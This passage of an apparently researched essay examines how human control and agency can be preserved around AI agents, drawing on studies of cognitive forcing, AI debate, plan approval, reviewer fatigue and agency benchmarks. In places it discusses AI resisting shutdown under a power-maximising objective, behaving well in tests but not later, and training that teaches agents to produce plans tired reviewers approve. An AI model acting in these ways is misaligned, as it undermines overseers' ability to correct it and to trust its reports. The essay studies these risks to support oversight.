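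His examples are everyday machines. A phone camera sets the focus and corrects for shaky hands, but the user sees the picture before she takes it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, she can tap the friend on the screen to refocus. An elevator keeps its doors shut between floors and coordinates with other elevators, but the passenger picks the floor and watches the display, and firefighters can override the elevator.

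Shneiderman doesn't want both high automation and high human control everywhere. An airbag has to open before anyone could decide, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. For a case between these extremes, he compares ways to give a hospital patient painkillers. A fixed drip gives her no control. A machine that chooses doses from sensor readings can't measure how much pain she feels. A button lets her decide, but she could take too much. In the design he prefers, she presses the button, software works out a safe dose for her condition and explains any limit, and staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

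This is harder with an AI agent that chooses its own steps. An elevator passenger can express everything she wants with one button. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my mortgage" leaves it to decide which lenders to contact, what to tell them and which terms to accept, and can't preview the result. Shneiderman recommends small, reversible actions and a continuous display of what is happening, but an agent is useful largely because nobody has to watch each step.

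*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* argues that the two dimensions limit each other in practice. When a person steps in less often, she can correct fewer errors, so the agent should be able to change less. The paper considers two combinations workable. One is a "supertool", which can make powerful and even irreversible changes, but only when a person triggers each one. The other is a monitor that runs by itself but can only read. An agent that acts alone and changes official records is the hardest to justify.

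The supertool is close to Shneiderman's ideal, so his idea still applies to agents if people start each important operation. But he also calls for objective measures of control, and without them a company can describe almost any product with a stop button as high in both human control and automation.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

One way to keep people from accepting whatever an AI suggests is to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

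| Participants who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think prevented nearly half of the harm done by wrong suggestions. It didn't significantly improve their overall results, probably because they also rejected a few more good suggestions. The three forcing methods didn't differ significantly, so making people wait briefly may work as well as making them answer first. People tended to handle wrong suggestions worst when they liked and trusted the system most. Those who enjoy difficult thinking benefited more, which is a problem if the aim is to help inattentive reviewers.

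Later tests have been less encouraging. Answering first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did about nine percentage points better. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so making doctors harder to influence was unlikely to improve their results.

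The order affected the AI too. Doctors who went first pasted their answers in with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen a doctor's answers. A hospital could prevent this by withholding the doctor's answers until the AI had finished, instead of relying on the instruction.

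Answering first also leaves a record of what people thought without help, which is useful even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Such records let Everett and colleagues see that doctors' scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. With similar records, a bank could find out whether its loan officer's own judgement was getting worse, which it can't learn from how often she clicks "approve".

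### Hearing both sides

The agent in the farming study argued for one side, and most analysts went along with it. An obvious remedy is to have AI argue both sides. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this by asking people questions about stories they hadn't read, while two AIs that had read them argued for different answers. People answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help.

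Those questions had correct answers, and the AIs could quote the story as evidence. When both options are defensible, as in the farming study, a debate can't settle which is right, but it can make people aware that they have a choice. Such a debate might have helped the many analysts who adopted the agent's method without asking about alternatives, provided the AI argued equally well for each side.

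Similarly, the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised both opinions. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors got no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot, so the summary may have helped. But only 8% of doctors in the later trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, and this difference could also explain the improvement.

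### Fewer approvals

People who approve one plan instead of 50 commands should have more attention for each approval. Claude Code's users do reject plans far more often than single commands. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people questions about a plan helps them find its flaws.

The study's 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a step in the wrong order. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to say what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

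People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. In a second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, accurate feedback was less likely when people looked for assumptions than when they got no questions. This contradicts the raw figures, so the study is poor evidence that such questions help. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question most helpful, though it had no clear benefit.

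Also, approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Experienced programmers often assume it will, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Software could enforce part of the plan. If the plan is to edit three files, for instance, the software could block changes to a fourth until the user approves a new plan.

### Time to undo a mistake

Write staging holds an agent's changes as drafts, which makes mistakes easier to correct but not easier to notice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* doesn't test whether staging helps reviewers catch more errors, and there is little reason to expect it to. If the loan officer misses four out of five wrongful refusals when she reads finished letters, she will probably miss about as many when she reads drafts.

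The delay is more useful if it gives somebody else a chance to check the decision. The bank could send each applicant the facts behind a planned refusal and give her a week to correct them. She knows her own income, and she has a much stronger reason to read the file than an employee who has already read a hundred that day. This would catch factual mistakes but not a bad lending rule, and it would work less well for applicants who struggle with paperwork.

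### Practising without the machine

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators might run a plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people who supervise AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. They don't test this or say how much practice is enough.

Practice on real cases can also hurt people. Suppose the loan officer keeps up her skills by deciding ten applications a day without the AI, and gets 80% right. Two applicants a day would get a wrong answer. The bank could avoid much of this harm by running the AI on the same applications afterwards and having a colleague review any disagreement before replying to applicants. The loan officer would still get practice and quick feedback, though mistakes that she and the AI both made could go uncaught.

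### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an AI agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires, such as attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task. They conclude that current agents make effective oversight less likely, even when the agents' makers recommend it.

The paper also describes how this could get worse. Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the developers treat her approval as a sign of quality, training will produce more plans like that without anyone intending it, and the next reviewer will find it even easier to stop checking. This remains a hypothesis, since the paper doesn't show it happening in a real product.

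Some of their remedies apply at the moment of decision. Before a high-stakes approval, the software might display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" Others are up to employers, who could schedule breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and make sure a reviewer doesn't profit from what she approves. If a reviewer missed a planted error, the employer could give her a break or more training.

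Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that employers watch for reviewers who approve as much as ever while spending less time on each case. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to meet the measure without reviewing carefully. If the bank tracked the time its loan officer spent on each file, she could open the file, wait a minute and approve it without reading it.

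They reply to three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** A search engine returns pages for its user to judge, whereas an agent needs her to authorise a series of actions while it is running.
- **Better explanations will solve the problem.** People rarely study each explanation, and an explanation can increase their trust in a wrong answer.
- **Well-aligned AI won't need oversight.** Developers often align AI by training it on human ratings, and tired people give poor ratings.

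The evidence that AI makes experts lose their skills is more mixed than the paper suggests. Much of the argument still holds, though, because inattention alone is enough to make oversight fail, even if reviewers keep all their skills. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because every break, rotation and second opinion makes human review more expensive.

### An agent that protects people's agency

The AI could do some of this work itself. It could ask the loan officer for her view before giving its own, point out when a case depends on a value judgement, and leave certain decisions to her even if she tried to hand them over. It could still act alone for long periods, so it wouldn't be Tool AI. People's agency would depend on how the AI behaves rather than on a limit.

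*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six kinds of behaviour that might support agency, using 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. Another model graded the answers.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information instead of guessing | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual priority instead of steering her towards, say, more money | 42% |
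| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user, even if she asks the model to make it | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser, for example | 33% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at accepting unusual values. xAI's models did well at accepting unusual values and correcting misinformation, but were the worst at leaving important decisions to the user. Scores could also change a lot between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. All of these models are now old, but the drop shows that a developer can't assume a newer model will do as well as its predecessor.

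The benchmark grades a model's individual replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone ends up with more control over her life. Some of the criteria are also debatable. Someone who asks an AI to choose between two jobs has already decided to let it choose, and a refusal overrides that decision. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases and warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

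### Turning human power into a formula

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving an AI the explicit goal of increasing people's power, by which they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI would list *n* goals a person might have and estimate the probability *V* that she could achieve each one if she tried. In one version of their formula, her power is:

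*W* = log₂ (*V*₁² + *V*₂² + … + *V*ₙ²)

Suppose a borrower can get whichever of four loans she chooses. Each *V* is 1, so her power is log₂ 4, or 2. If each application would succeed only half the time, each *V* is 0.5, the squares sum to 4 × 0.25, or 1, and her power is log₂ 1, or 0. Squaring the probabilities gives the AI a reason to make her options reliable as well as numerous.

To prevent the AI from making a few people very powerful, the objective gives extra weight to those with the least power. In a simple version, the AI adds up 1/2^*W* for everyone, where *W* is a person's power, and tries to keep the total low. If one person has a power of 4 and another has 0, the total is 1/16 + 1, or about 1.06. If both have 2, it is 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.5. The AI would therefore prefer the equal arrangement, even though total power is 4 in both cases. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving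 AI* (2026) develops this idea to share power fairly across people and over time.

The AI wouldn't try to learn what people want, so it couldn't cite a person's real preferences as a reason to override her choice. It would also assume that people expect the worst of any action it hasn't ruled out, which would give it a reason to make commitments, such as promising to respond to a certain command in a certain way. Because Heitzig and Potham worry about maximizing an imperfect measure, the AI would choose higher-scoring actions more often but wouldn't always take the highest-scoring one.

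How much power the AI thinks people have depends heavily on its list of goals. If it counts ten nearly identical loans as ten different goals, a borrower who can choose among them looks more powerful than someone who can choose between a loan and a grant. The objective could also give the AI a reason to resist being switched off, if the AI calculated that people would have less power without it. Heitzig and Potham expect the objective to favour accepting correction, but that depends on how accurately the AI models people and its own effect on them.

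*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to a coding assistant. The assistant helps the programmer reach the next important decision, which it identifies by how uncertain a language model is about what comes next. It could then write the routine code and leave the interesting choices to her. But a model can be certain about a choice the programmer should still make. The agent in the farming study consistently preferred the same methods even without instructions to favour them, so an assistant like this one might have treated the choice of method as routine.

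### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic already give their models written guidance that covers human agency. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces the October 2026 version of OpenAI's guidance, which lists human agency as one of five values. The guidance's foundation is another of the five, faithfulness to human intent. Within limits set by OpenAI, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it. Faithfulness to intent can conflict with human agency. If the loan officer tells the AI to stop explaining its decisions and just give her the letters to sign, following her instructions would leave her with less judgement of her own.

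Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider whether they would, on reflection, approve of relying on it. A programmer who wants working code may be happy not to learn how it works, but a student may not be.

The constitution also covers collective agency. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an official might refuse. This would restore an obstacle that obedient AI removes, but the public would then depend on a company to decide which orders are illegitimate.

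### When the AI calls on the person

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles by having an AI run the whole task and call on a person when it needs her help, much as an agent calls a web search. The AI works from a profile of her skills, her knowledge, and the decisions that require her approval.

Tang and colleagues compared a system that puts the AI in charge with an ordinary AI assistant in a study of 32 people. Half planned trips and half outlined stories, and each person used both systems for 15 minutes. With the AI in charge, people got better results and reported less work on the kind of task AI is good at. The researchers say that "tool" describes how the AI coordinates the work and doesn't reduce the person's authority.

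The traveller keeps some agency. If the AI asks whether she cares more about cost or comfort, she uses her own judgement, and her answer changes the trip. But the AI chooses the questions. If it never asks whether she would rather take the train, she may not notice that it has decided on flights. The loan officer has the same problem in her third job, where the AI chooses which cases she sees.

Her agency therefore depends on whether she can see the whole plan, raise a question the AI didn't ask, and take over. Those powers may be enough for a holiday she has requested, and she may want to be spared the details. The courier an agent hired to collect a laptop was also a human tool, but she saw only her part of the job and had no say in the rest. The study measured results and people's experience in short sessions, so it doesn't show whether they could still run the task themselves after a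 year of answering the AI's questions.

### Trusting the AI or trusting the reviewer

Whether an AI agent protects people's agency depends on its values, which nobody can yet verify. It might ask the right questions during tests and fail to ask them later. Even a model with no bad intentions can fail, as the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial did despite instructions to analyse each case independently. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes part of this objection. It says Claude should generally put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

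Supporters of such agents can reply that tool limits rely on people to check the AI, and people often don't. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved a dangerous command. A loan applicant gains little from an officer who approves every decision the AI makes, and might be better off with an AI that reliably flagged doubtful refusals for the officer.

This is a good argument against treating human approval as the safe default, but the two kinds of failure have different consequences. A careless officer affects the applicants whose files she handles, while a flaw in a popular model can affect every bank that uses it at the same time. The developer can also change the model's values in the next release without giving the banks or their customers any say.

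Permission limits require less trust in both the model and the reviewer. The bank could let the agent decide how to present a case and when to ask for the officer's view, while separate software prevents it from sending a refusal on its own. An agent with bad values could still mislead the officer, but she would have a better chance of noticing if she kept deciding ten applications a day before seeing the agent's assessments.
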